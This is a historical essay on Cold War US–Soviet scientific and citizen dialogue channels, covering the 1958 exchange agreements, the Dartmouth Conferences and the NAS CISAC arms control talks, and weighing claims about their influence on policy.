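# Cold War scientific channels: the US–Soviet exchange agreements, the Dartmouth Conferences and the CISAC dialogues

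## What did the 1958 exchange agreement set up, and what passed through it?

Track II dialogue is discussion of matters between states by people who do not represent their governments. Official negotiation is called Track I, and meetings that mix officials with private participants are called Track 1.5. According to the National Academies in Washington, definitions vary, but all stress unofficial channels and the pursuit of peace. During the Cold War, American scientists and private citizens met Soviet counterparts through several such channels. Three of them lasted for decades: the scientific exchanges that grew out of a US–Soviet agreement of January 1958, the Dartmouth Conferences of public figures from 1960, and the closed arms control talks that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) opened in 1981. The Pugwash conferences, an international series on nuclear weapons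 started by scientists in 1957, ran alongside them.

The channels were unofficial mainly on the American side, because the two countries' academies of sciences were different kinds of institution. The NAS is a private honorary society that advises the US government and has no laboratories of its own. The Soviet Academy of Sciences belonged to the state and ran the institutes that did nearly all Soviet basic research. In *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (1976), Robert Byrnes, a historian who had chaired the American universities' committee for exchanges with the USSR, quotes a description of it as "the holding company for much of the Soviet Union's gigantic scientific establishment". The NAS wanted to help any competent, interested American go, while the Soviet Academy chose fields in which the country was weak and sent people on missions to strengthen them.

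The exchange was less independent of government than many American scientists had hoped, according to *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history from the National Research Council, the academies' own operating arm. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, paid for the American half, and either government could stop a visit by refusing a visa. The exchange counts as Track II only in a loose sense, both because of this government role and because most of what passed through it was research, with little discussion of matters between states.

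### The bargain of 1958

In 1955 the leaders and then the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva and discussed wider contacts with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government rejected the multilateral programmes the West preferred but suggested making some of the proposals bilateral. The final negotiations began in October 1957 and took three months. On 27 January 1958 William Lacy, the State Department's adviser on East–West exchanges, and Georgy Zarubin, the outgoing Soviet ambassador, signed what became known as the Lacy–Zarubin agreement.

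The agreement's fourteen sections covered films, broadcasting, farming, medicine, students, tourism and ballet, among other subjects. Many specified details such as the number of delegates, the cities they would visit and the names of individual pianists. The negotiators settled very little about exchanges of scientists and, at Soviet initiative, left the two academies to work out a programme themselves.

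The US government wanted to reach the Soviet public through exhibitions, publications and performers, and hoped that Soviet visitors would go home with ideas that would slowly make their society more like America's. The Soviet government wanted technology, so American officials often withheld approval of technical exchanges until the Soviet side accepted cultural and informational ones, according to the National Research Council.

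Washington benefited from the trade through exhibitions, which the State Department considered the most immediately useful item in the package. About 2.7 million people visited the American National Exhibition in Moscow in 1959. Washington gained less from the clauses on publications and broadcasting, most of which, by Byrnes's account, the Soviet government never carried out. But Roman Reinhardt, who teaches diplomacy in Moscow, uses a US Senate report to show that the two sides had completed about 75 percent of the agreement's projects by the summer of 1959. In the first year, 58 American scientists, professors and students went to the Soviet Union, and 54 Soviet ones came to the United States.

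### The interacademy agreement as a working design

Detlev Bronk, the president of the NAS, was not eager to sign an exchange agreement. He thought scientists should travel and work abroad without any organisation's help, and many of his colleagues doubted that they had much to learn in Moscow. He visited in April 1958, partly because the State Department asked him to, and took home a draft from Alexander Nesmeyanov, the Soviet Academy's president. The two men signed an agreement on 9 July 1959.

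The National Research Council reprints the text, which is short and practical. Each academy would send about 20 prominent scientists, at least half of them academy members, to lecture, hold seminars and look at research in progress during 1959–60. Separate provisions covered short study visits and research stays of up to a year. For these, the sending academy had to give at least three months' notice of each visitor's topics, dates and preferred institutions, and ten days' notice of departure once the host had accepted.

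The academies shared the costs. The sending academy paid salaries and travel to the main destination. The host paid for travel within the country, lodging, medical care and research materials, and opened its laboratories, libraries and archives without charge. The agreement ran for two years, after which the academies would discuss the next period. They signed ten more two-year agreements between 1961 and 1979.

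Reciprocity, the rule that each side sends and receives about as much as the other, is clearest in the appendices, where the academies counted visits in person-months (one visitor staying for one month).

| | Soviet requests in the US | American requests in the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| One-month visits | 18 person-months | 17 person-months |
| Examples | Automatic control and information theory; the latest spectroscopic apparatus; aeroelasticity and gas dynamics; photosynthesis | Probability and stochastic processes; cosmic rays; weather prediction; physiology of the nervous system |
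| Long research stays | 32 person-months | 32 person-months |
| Fields | Radiospectroscopy; steroid chemistry; high-molecular compounds; metallurgical processes; information theory; biochemistry | Solar physics; non-linear systems; conditioned reflexes; physiology of stress; celestial mechanics; polymer chemistry |

The two columns total almost the same number of months, but the Soviet requests were more practical. Soviet planners asked for instruments, control engineering and metallurgy, which an industrial ministry could use. The Americans asked largely for mathematics, astronomy and the physiology of reflexes, fields where Russian science had a strong tradition and where a visitor mostly brought home ideas. But six of the fourteen short-visit fields, including cancer biochemistry and influenza, appear on both lists, and more than half of the Soviet list for short visits was biology or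 medicine. The American request on non-linear systems also covered mechanical and electrical applications.

A 1985 comparison by the White House science office helps explain the pattern. It rated Soviet work comparable to American work in mathematics, theoretical physics and lasers, and weaker in computer science, molecular biology and most experimental fields. Each academy sought exchanges in fields where the other was strong. But the value of a month with a mathematician is hard to compare with that of a month in an American control laboratory, and counting months doesn't account for the difference.

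Equal quotas did not guarantee that equal numbers of scientists travelled. Using the archives of both academies, Amramina (2021) found in *A Common Language of the Earth* that 28 Soviet and 18 American scientists travelled under the agreement in 1961. By 1963 the figures were 22 and 23 respectively. The host could also keep a field off the list, as the Soviet side did with genetics in 1959. Bronk guessed that it wanted to avoid embarrassment over Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose campaign against genetics had enjoyed state backing. At American insistence, the agreements stopped specifying fields from 1964.

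Reciprocity made it as easy for each side to match the other's refusals as its favours. In 1961 the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists bound for American conferences because Moscow had closed areas of the country to American visitors. A few years later the Atomic Energy Commission turned away a Soviet student of nuclear energy because the Soviet side had earlier refused American ones. Amramina found that scientists and the foreign secretary of the NAS complained bitterly about such decisions.

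### Volume, value and the dispute over technology transfer

The second agreement, of 1962, allowed about 90 person-months a year in each direction. The annual level reached 167 person-months each way in the mid-1970s, equivalent to only about fourteen people from each side abroad at any one time. It fell to about 50 in the early 1980s, which the National Research Council attributes to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation. The academies had also held 23 joint workshops by 1981, on subjects from mathematics to the life sciences. Amramina's tables for 1968–69 show only 14 travellers each way under the formal agreements, while more than a thousand Americans and several hundred Soviet scholars travelled outside them, mostly for congresses.

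In 1977 an NAS panel under the economist Carl Kaysen surveyed more than 100 American participants in the exchanges. It concluded that the United States had gained substantial scientific benefits, but that the less tangible gains were more valuable: American scientists could keep up with Soviet work, and the international scientific community had grown. The panel thought that Americans had probably taught more than they had learned, and expected the balance to become more even. It was not very worried about technology transfer, the passing of militarily or commercially useful know-how to the other side, because the programme dealt mostly with basic research.

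That confidence did not last in Washington. The Soviet side kept pressing for industrial and engineering topics, and American university research was becoming more applied. By the early 1980s a group of officials, mostly in the Defense Department, wanted to isolate Soviet science. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the critics' case in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, which listed sensitive subjects including submarine sonar, aerial photography and lasers. But it wanted to keep the exchanges and have a bipartisan committee evaluate them and report to Congress.

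The NAS answered with a second panel, under Dale Corson of Cornell University, which published *Scientific Communication and National Security* in 1982. The panel accepted much of the critics' argument, agreeing that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it directly relevant to weapons, and was giving intelligence assignments to some of its exchange visitors. But it found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss.

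The evidence for that last claim came from six panel members with the highest security clearance, who met intelligence officials twice. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) endorsed a senior official's view that only a very small percentage of the militarily useful technology had come from exchanges of scientists and students. The official attributed about 70 percent to operations involving Soviet and East European intelligence services. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications.

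The misuse they describe was real but mostly minor. Visitors strayed beyond their agreed field, spent long hours in the library on other subjects or tried to avoid their itinerary. The most serious cases involved intelligence "drops" and attempts to examine secure containers. Deutch and colleagues could not link any of it to a significant loss that had helped an identifiable Soviet weapon. They also doubted some of the suspicion, noting that most American researchers would look suspect on their own campuses by the same tests. The United States gained from the exchanges too, since American participants had supplied significant intelligence on Soviet military technology.

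The record supports the conclusion that a screened exchange, mostly in basic science, leaked little, but it does not prove that open exchange was harmless. Intelligence agencies had concentrated on the larger leaks and, apart from foreign visitors, had not looked hard at open communication. Losses through visitors were low partly because of screening. A federal committee called COMEX checked proposed programmes in advance and formally reviewed about 7 percent of them. It judged about a third of those reviewed, or roughly one in forty of all proposed programmes, to pose significant problems, and it usually asked for a changed itinerary instead of refusing the visit.

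The Corson panel's remedy followed from that. It proposed leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met four tests together:

- it was developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application;
- it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
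- the United States was the only source, or shared it only with friendly countries whose controls were as secure.

For research that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would accept limited measures, such as barring certain foreign nationals from a project or giving the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript. Beyond these measures, it preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy," meaning that the United States should focus on staying ahead and worry less about what visitors see.

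### The Sakharov suspension

In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, the nuclear physicist and dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. (The academies' own history dates the exile to 1979.) Sakharov was a foreign associate of the NAS, and in February its Council suspended joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives with the Soviet Academy for six months. It then extended the ban, which lasted until 1985.

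The NAS suspended only the visible, collective events that signalled approval. Planned activities in physics, science policy and experimental psychology stopped. Individual visits continued because the Council held that each scientist should decide as a matter of conscience. The Council also exempted the new arms control talks.

The NAS reversed the policy while Sakharov was still in exile. According to the National Research Council, the NAS Council had realised by 1985 that its links with the Soviet Academy were too weak for it to hope to prompt help in human rights cases. The sanction had undermined the NAS's own means of pressing its demand. Resuming contact had limited effect, as the Soviet Academy's leaders would take up cases only of former academy employees, who made up less than 10 percent of the scientists on the American lists. In 1988 the Soviet Academy's president admitted at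 a Moscow press conference that many scientists had suffered inappropriate treatment. By then thousands of people a year were getting permission to emigrate, so the political climate probably deserves more of the credit than the NAS does.

### Did the exchanges move politics or follow it?

Byrnes concluded from the travel figures that the exchanges had "reflected rather than directly affected the major changes in relations". The number of people exchanged tended to change about two years after political developments, whereas one would expect it to change first if the exchanges had been improving relations. American travel peaked in 1964 and 1965, after the thaw that produced the 1963 test ban treaty. Détente began in 1969, but the number of American participants in 1971 was the second lowest on record and did not rise substantially until 1973.

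Some of the lag probably arose because negotiators fixed quotas for two years at a time, so a change of mood in Moscow could not affect the numbers until the next agreement. That supports the point about direction, since governments were setting the numbers. But Byrnes counted all the official programmes together, and his series stops in the mid-1970s. Head counts also wouldn't show whether a handful of well-placed visitors changed their minds and later advised a minister. Byrnes thought Pugwash might have had considerable influence among top Soviet scientists and political leaders.

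The scientific programme also held up better than the totals suggest. Amramina argues that it did not depend on political events as other cultural exchanges did, and that Vietnam and the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia disrupted it without halting it. Krasnyak (2020) likewise finds that the wider exchanges continued unbroken until the Soviet Union dissolved, always under diplomatic supervision. These findings are good evidence that the exchanges were durable, but not that the visits improved relations.

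*How U.S.-Soviet Scientific and Technical Exchanges Helped End the Cold War* (American Diplomacy, 2019) makes the stronger claim that personal communication eventually got stalled arms talks moving again. Its example is 1985, when American scholars visited Moscow in January, a Soviet group came to the United States in September, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev began their summits. A new Soviet leader who wanted both summits and visits would explain those dates equally well. The National Research Council suggests instead that Soviet visitors began to doubt their own system after seeing open research and personal computers in ordinary offices. That is plausible, but the Council ran the programme it is making the case for, and Soviet visitors' doubts about their own government would not by themselves mean better relations with the United States.

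Fokin and Yanovskaya (2025) judged that the academic exchanges failed in their main aim of bringing the two regimes closer, but helped form a new generation of American specialists on the Soviet Union. The available evidence better supports Byrnes's view of relations between the governments. The case for the exchanges is stronger on what Americans learned about Soviet science and society.

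## How did the Dartmouth Conferences work, and what came of them?

The Dartmouth Conferences brought American and Soviet citizens together to argue about relations between their countries, including arms, trade and wars elsewhere. Some participants could take what they heard to a president or a premier, which makes the conferences a better test than the academies' research exchanges of whether unofficial talks can change policy.

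### From Moscow to Hanover

Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, had helped found SANE, a movement against nuclear weapons. Philip Stewart, a long-serving participant, writes in *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue* (2021) that Cousins went to Moscow in May 1959, with President Eisenhower's blessing, to propose a meeting of prominent citizens. He proposed it to the Soviet Peace Committee, which answered to the Communist Party's International Department and had never organised a meeting with Americans who were not pro-Soviet. His listeners laughed at his jokes but responded coolly to his criticism of Soviet nuclear testing and human rights, and he left with only the promise of a reply.

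The committee got permission in October. Its interpreter, Alice Bobrysheva, believed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, must have stepped in personally. That is a guess, though the second conference, in 1961, took place at a Communist Party resort next to Khrushchev's villa in Crimea.

The first conference met for a week from 28 October 1960 at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960), it was part of the exchanges agreed between the two governments, beginning with the Lacy–Zarubin agreement, and the organisers consulted the State Department. The Ford Foundation paid for the American participants and the meeting itself. The Kettering Foundation, a research foundation in Ohio, took over the American side in 1970.

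Cousins and a small planning committee, which included Dartmouth's president and a Ford Foundation official, selected the Americans. Cousins wanted people whose careers would undercut the Soviet picture of an "imperialist" West, so the group included the choreographer Agnes de Mille and a Broadway playwright as well as the diplomat George Kennan and Jerome Wiesner, an electronics researcher at MIT. The Peace Committee organised the Soviet side, which included a composer, a film director, a radiologist and the head of the Soviet Baptists. Later Soviet delegations drew more of their members from institutes that advised the leadership on foreign policy.

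Former officials and business people served a different purpose. Robert Graham, in *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.–Soviet Understanding* (1973), attributes the idea to Eisenhower, who thought that respected citizens with access to power could discuss proposals in private, and that the governments could then take up the promising ones without losing face. Stewart, however, writes that nobody expected the conference to influence policy directly. By the fifth meeting, in 1969, the organisers were seeking influence through meetings with officials, and in 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig suggested points for the Americans to stress.

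### The format, and what Saunders made of it

Participants were to speak as private individuals, off the record, and the meetings ran for five days or more to leave time for meals and walks. Stewart concedes that "private" had little meaning in the Soviet Union, where the law put everyone's interests below the state's. The two countries took turns hosting, and each side supplied a co-chair, with no outside mediator. Stewart argues in *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations* that joint control of the money, agenda and participants mattered because it made the sides equal.

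The Soviet organisers used the early plenary sessions (full meetings of both delegations) to promote official policy and denounce American actions. By the early 1980s the participants called this "dumping" and confined it to the first hour.

Around the same time, much of the work moved into standing task forces that met between plenaries. The task force on regional conflicts first met in 1982 and usually gathered twice a year. Its chairs were Harold Saunders, a former assistant secretary of state who had helped negotiate the Camp David accords, and Yevgeny Primakov, a Soviet specialist on the Middle East. A task force on arms control met 15 times between 1983 and 1992. The Sustained Dialogue Institute's *International Work* counts 142 conference sessions by mid-2015, fewer than twenty of which were plenaries. Membership was also steadier in the task forces, and Stewart attended 120 of the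 first 148 sessions.

Saunders built his idea of sustained dialogue on this experience. He means repeated meetings of much the same people, who work on the relationship between their two groups as well as on the dispute in front of them. The fullest explanation is in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, 2000), which uses that broader term for the method. Negotiators follow instructions, defend a position and must bring home a text that can survive ratification. Participants in a dialogue speak only for themselves, cannot bind anyone, and try to understand what the other side needs and fears. They aim to come away with a new way of seeing the problem, which officials may pick up when their own policies stall. Saunders describes five stages:

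1. People decide whether to meet the adversary at all.
2. They set out their grievances and map the issues between them.
3. They choose one or two problems and use them to examine the relationship underneath.
4. They work out what blocks a change, which steps could remove the obstacles and who could take them.
5. They ask what they can do outside the room, usually as individuals.

Saunders doesn't think every group follows this order, and he thinks negotiators sometimes talk this way too. He recalls useful walks at Camp David, after which the delegates still had to return to drafting.

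### Kiev, July 1971

The sixth conference, held in Kiev, was closer to Track 1.5 than to pure Track II because both delegations included public officials. It is unusually well documented because a participant, Senator Frank Church of Idaho, reported on it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Church's *Interview with Kosygin* (1971) reprints the communiqué and the list of participants. The American delegation, led by the retired general James Gavin, included the banker David Rockefeller, the former UN ambassador Charles Yost and, for the first time, two serving senators. The Soviet delegation included the head of the state weather service and a deputy head of department at Gosplan, the state planning commission. A Russian web page, *Dartmouth Dialogue*, nevertheless states that no public officials took part in the conferences.

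The agenda was East–West trade, the environment and the United Nations. Mark Hatfield, the other senator, complained that the Soviet speakers opened with routine attacks on American imperialism. He had hoped that the environment would be an easier topic, but the weather chief, Yevgeny Fedorov, began by saying that pollution would end when every country became socialist. Hatfield responded by bringing up the Soviet fishing fleet off Oregon. After that exchange, the Soviet side accepted an American proposal for experts to work together, and a date was then set for the first visit. Hatfield found the same Soviet participants much more flexible at meals.

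The joint communiqué was mostly cautious. It backed normal trade in non-strategic goods, a stronger UN and an early end to the war in Vietnam, and recorded an American proposal for a world environmental institute. On arms, it only welcomed an understanding about the strategic arms limitation talks (SALT) that the governments had already reached on 20 May.

On 16 July the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, received Church, Gavin, Rockefeller and Yost in the Kremlin for nearly two and a half hours. They were his first American visitors in six months. Kosygin said that arms control was the key to the other disputes and that an agreement should not give either side another leap forward. He spoke in most detail about trade. He said of American export controls, "What you refuse to sell us, we simply buy elsewhere." He suggested that American firms supply equipment for Soviet mines and take payment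 in copper, and he named Austria and Japan as countries that already had similar arrangements.

Rockefeller proposed proceeding through a pilot project, a committee that the conference had already set up, or talks between the governments. Kosygin left the choice to the Americans but warned twice that any proposal needed the full approval of the US government, so that officials would not overrule it later, as had happened with an offer from Ford. He was willing to explore an idea through a private channel, but he knew that Rockefeller, as a banker, could not issue an export licence.

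The conference worked differently by its fourteenth meeting, held in Hanover in May 1984. Cousins and Georgy Arbatov, who directed the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States, led 18 American and 12 Soviet participants. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the record* (1984) reported that the organisers admitted no journalists and issued no public statement, although Kettering would publish the substance later. CISAC's privacy rule was stricter still. Without a communiqué, participants didn't have to spend the last day negotiating its wording, but historians have less evidence of what the talks achieved.

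### Testing the claims of influence

The third conference opened in Andover, Massachusetts, on 21 October 1962 and ran through most of the Cuban missile crisis. Cousins recalled that its discussions led directly to his role as a go-between for President Kennedy, Khrushchev and Pope John XXIII. Graham credits that mission with the release of a Catholic bishop from Soviet imprisonment, Khrushchev's pledge of greater religious freedom, and movement towards nuclear arms talks.

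The bishop's release is the most convincing of the three, because it is a specific result that a personal envoy could plausibly obtain. The link to arms talks is weak, because SALT did not begin until 1969. All of this depends heavily on Cousins's account of his own mission. Even if he was right, the conference contributed a go-between whom the leaders trusted. That is valuable, but it does not show that a week of discussion in Andover changed anyone's policy.

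Graham writes that the trade proposals Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev made at their 1972 summit had their "genesis" in Kiev. He says Kosygin asked the visitors to tell Nixon that he heartily agreed with the conference's recommendations. Church's report, written within three months of the interview and partly from Yost's detailed notes, includes no such message. It records Rockefeller saying that the Nixon administration had already taken some steps to expand trade. Graham also says the interview lasted about four hours and calls the visitors trade specialists, a description that fits only Rockefeller. The Kiev conference probably gave Washington a useful early signal of what Moscow would accept, but Church's report doesn't support Graham's claim that the trade policy began there.

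Cousins made a similar claim after the 1972 conference, where Americans had protested the heavy fee that Moscow charged Jews who wanted to emigrate. After reports that the Soviet government had relaxed the fee, he telephoned Dartmouth's president to say that Moscow was responding to the participants and to a student vigil. Graham offers no evidence for this beyond the timing.

Saunders makes the broadest claim, that participants in Dartmouth and a handful of similar dialogues produced many of the speeches and articles that became known as the "new political thinking" under Mikhail Gorbachev. Arbatov and Primakov were both in Kiev, and Primakov later left the task force for a senior post under Gorbachev. But Moscow sent such people to Dartmouth because they already advised the leadership, and they would probably have been writing speeches in the late 1980s anyway. Saunders does not show that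 the ideas appeared in the records of the talks before they appeared in the participants' other work, or compare these writers with colleagues who never attended, so he does not establish that the conference shaped the ideas. He also co-chaired the task force whose members he credits.

Two smaller episodes are easier to accept. In 1986 Arbatov gave his American counterparts copies of the arms control proposals the Soviet side had made at the Reykjavik summit, and in 1988 American members of an economic task force contributed to a Soviet draft law on joint ventures. Useful information passed between the two sides in both cases, but neither is evidence that a government changed course as a result.

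### Why the question is so hard to settle

The fullest history is James Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained* (2002). According to its publisher's summary, the conferences' impact "can never be measured precisely, but it was substantial." It is easier to defend the claim that the impact can't be measured precisely than the claim that it was substantial. Voorhees drew on extensive documents and interviews, but he was an associate of the Kettering Foundation, which had paid for the conferences, and Saunders and a Soviet participant, Vitaly Zhurkin, wrote the closing chapter. They knew the conferences better than any outsider could, but they also had reasons to think well of them. Memory is unreliable even on small points. Stewart, for instance, quotes George Kistiakowsky and calls him a "Soviet academician," but Kistiakowsky was a Harvard chemist and Eisenhower's former science adviser.

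The psychologist Nadim Rouhana, whose questions Saunders reports, asks whether people learn anything in the meetings, whether they retain it after they leave, whether they use it in politics, and whether that use changes the conflict. The evidence for Dartmouth is reasonable on the first question and weaker on the later ones. Participants were never a random sample, and many attended other meetings, such as Pugwash, where they could have picked up the same ideas. There is also no way to observe how the Cold War would have gone without the conference.

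Saunders says policymakers can ask a simpler question, which is whether the group adds to the overall capacity for making peace. That is a sensible way to decide whether to fund a modest project, but almost any well-run meeting of influential people would pass, including one that was pleasant and informative but changed no decision. It would be better to record participants' views and official policy before each meeting, then look for specific changes afterwards. Such records are hard to keep and harder to publish, however, because participants speak candidly only when the meetings are private.

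### After 1990

The plenaries stopped after 1990. Yuri Shafranik, a former Russian energy minister who later co-chaired the conference, explains in a foreword to Stewart's history that unofficial talks seemed to have served their purpose once the two countries' leaders were talking directly. In 1993 a team of Russians and Americans took the conference's method to Tajikistan, then in civil war, and the Sustained Dialogue Institute reports that several participants went on to join the UN-sponsored peace negotiations. The Tajik dialogue continued until 2005, and its participants worked on national reconciliation after the 1997 peace agreement and later on local development.

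The plenaries resumed in 2014, when the conflict in Ukraine had cut off much official contact. The *Dartmouth Dialogue* page credits an American initiative, while Shafranik says he took his role at the request of representatives of Russia's highest authorities. The Russian side therefore still had the state's approval. Defense One's *Breaking Down US-Russian Distrust With Time, Talk, and Meals* (2016), a participant's account of the 146th session, describes the conference as one of the few remaining Track II dialogues between the countries. In 2017 its American members met Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister whom the Wilson Center's *Moscow and Washington Stopping the Slide* calls one of Washington's few current official points of contact with Russia.

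Shafranik wrote in 2021 that the conference was still functioning, and Linda Feldmann wrote about it in *How US-Russian citizens' diplomacy caught fire* (2021), just before that June's summit between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. There appears to be no public report of a session since then, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The conference may have lapsed, but the lack of reports is weak evidence of this because it has often met without telling the press.

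## How did CISAC's closed talks with Soviet and Chinese scientists work, and did they change policy?

The NAS created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980, mainly to discuss nuclear weapons with Soviet scientists while the two governments were hardly discussing them. CISAC's meetings were smaller and more technical than the Dartmouth Conferences, which had included bankers and playwrights. CISAC sent people who had designed warheads to Moscow and Beijing, where they met people who still built weapons or advised on them. Some claims about the meetings' influence are specific enough to check.

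### A private committee of insiders

In 1988 the committee had sixteen members, many with long government careers. Lew Allen had been chief of staff of the US Air Force and director of the National Security Agency. Michael May had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Richard Garwin of IBM had helped turn the hydrogen bomb into a usable weapon. Several others, including the committee's chairman, physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, had belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Richard Nixon dissolved in 1973. In *Controlled Exchanges*, the historian Zuoyue Wang (2019) stresses the continuity between the two committees.

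In 1959 Panofsky led the American delegation at official technical talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests in space. The governments had separated these talks from the political negotiations, but each delegation's scientific findings matched its government's interests. The Soviet scientists, for example, kept finding that verification would be easier than the Americans thought. Panofsky later called the separation "essentially a failure". CISAC's meetings covered technical and policy questions together.

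He explained CISAC's rules to a Chinese audience in 1988. The money came entirely from private foundations and accumulated general funds. The committee told US officials about its plans and reported to them on the proceedings. Before its first trip to China, for example, the delegation spent a day in Washington that included a State Department briefing on how Beijing made arms control policy. The two sides issued no communiqués, joint statements or public reports.

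Panofsky favored the privacy rule because he believed it made people franker. He thought Pugwash and Dartmouth existed partly to influence public opinion, whereas CISAC's talks had to be "totally private" while remaining open to the governments. When a Chinese participant asked whether the committee's advice influenced decisions, Panofsky answered that "we can't be certain".

### The Soviet side

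The Soviet delegation needed permission from the Communist Party's leadership. The CPSU Central Committee's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980) contains the Secretariat's resolution of 16 December 1980, which approved preliminary talks in Moscow in January 1981. The Secretariat told the Soviet Academy to agree on the delegation's members and instructions with the party's science department and the Foreign Ministry, then submit them for confirmation. All five secretaries who voted supported the resolution.

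The Academy's supporting letter said that the Americans hoped to pass recommendations to their own government "without giving them excessive publicity". Party leaders therefore knew from the start that they were approving a channel to the US government. The letter also mentioned an American suggestion that the talks could help restore the meetings the NAS had suspended that year, after Andrei Sakharov's exile.

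The resolution approved talks for January 1981 but doesn't show that they took place then. According to the National Research Council, the two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first regular one in January 1982, so either year can appear as the start. They had met 30 times by 2004.

Nikolai Inozemtsev, director of a Moscow foreign policy institute, was the Soviet group's first chair. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, succeeded him in 1982. Velikhov was also advising the Central Committee on advanced weapons, as von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) note in *An appreciation*. This created a lasting difference between the groups. The Americans could criticise their own government but had no authority over it, while the Soviet participants had much less freedom to depart from official positions, though some could take ideas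 directly to policymakers.

### The anti-satellite moratorium

The strongest claim for CISAC's influence concerns anti-satellite weapons. The two groups met in Washington in March 1983. Velikhov told Metta Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that the participants then looked for a promising subject and settled first on a ban on space weapons. He worked on it mainly with Garwin, who also wrote to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, outlining a possible treaty. A week after the meeting, Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for a defence against missiles.

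Back in Moscow, Velikhov spoke to Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, later chief of the general staff, and by his own account "we succeeded in putting on the moratorium". In August, Andropov told nine visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space.

Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked with Velikhov for decades, claims more modestly in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that the talks "helped persuade" the Soviet government. He adds that the draft treaty Moscow took to the United Nations that month owed a good deal to a model that Garwin and the physicist Kurt Gottfried had prepared with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. But von Hippel first met Velikhov in the summer of 1983, so he presumably learned about the March meeting from others.

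Moscow had other reasons to act. William Sweet reported in *Anti-satellite treaties* (1984) that it had already proposed a treaty in August 1981, five months before CISAC's first regular meeting. Soviet anti-satellite weapons were unreliable, and a newer heat-seeking interceptor had failed at least five of its six tests. The United States was developing a faster weapon that an F-15 fighter could launch. The Soviet Union would have given up little in a mutual halt and might have stopped a better American system.

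The timing also had other possible explanations. *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed* (NZPA-Reuter, 1983) reported that Western military experts thought the pledge coincided with an American test planned for that month or the next. In July the US Senate had voted 91–0 to put conditions on such tests. Andropov may have thought a gesture to visiting senators would encourage them.

Pavel Podvig (2013) used the papers of a senior Soviet party adviser on the defence industry and found that the initiative was not a direct response to SDI. He sees it as an extension of earlier Soviet efforts and a reaction to scientists campaigning against anti-satellite weapons. For the scientists' role, however, he cites newspapers and another scholar's history instead of party records. Their campaign also included public petitions and published model treaties, so his evidence does not show what CISAC added.

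The treaty text is the most promising evidence that CISAC influenced Soviet policy. Specialists considered the 1983 Soviet draft a clear improvement on the 1981 draft, which fits von Hippel's claim that the Soviet drafters borrowed from Garwin and Gottfried's model. But that model was available as a booklet, and Soviet officials could have read it without meeting anyone. CISAC probably affected the timing and form of a step that Moscow already had reasons to take.

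The moratorium was a limited step because it stopped tests but allowed development to continue. Podvig found that the Soviet government started work on an air-launched weapon in 1984, two weeks after the second test of its American equivalent. The government accepted an updated ground-launched interceptor for service in April 1991. The Reagan administration never matched the moratorium, though Congress halted further American tests in 1985.

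### Hard to reach, quick to act

In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista suggests why such a narrow channel might matter. He argues that disarmament advocates working across borders had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, they were freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them carried out. This implies that a centralised state is hard for outsiders to reach but can act quickly once they reach the right person, because the leader needs fewer people's consent.

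In May 1986 the Soviet Academy agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to place earthquake sensors near nuclear test sites. Velikhov regarded the project as a continuation of the programme that had begun at the 1983 CISAC meeting. The Politburo discussed the plan without approving it, and the military objected. Mikhail Gorbachev then gave Velikhov an ambiguous answer, which Velikhov treated as permission, and American seismologists were working in Kazakhstan by July. Their Soviet colleagues waited about two years for access to Nevada.

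Podvig's documents show the limits of that speed. A commission under Velikhov concluded that prototype laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still won approval in July 1985 for a huge research programme in response to SDI. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel the ground-launched interceptor, but the industry blocked every attempt. A Soviet leader could announce a halt to testing fairly easily but had much more difficulty stopping a weapons ministry from developing something.

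Access that depended on a few people was also easily lost. Velikhov was optimistic in the summer of 1983, but then the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which ended the opening. By then Andropov was often ill.

CISAC may have mattered more by educating its participants than by producing particular decisions. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space research institute, had benefited from talking to senior American physicists. Both men later urged Moscow to answer SDI with cheap countermeasures instead of copying it, and Gorbachev publicly adopted that position. But Velikhov had already helped review and reject a Soviet plan for orbital interceptors around 1980, so he did not need to learn from Americans that such systems had weaknesses.

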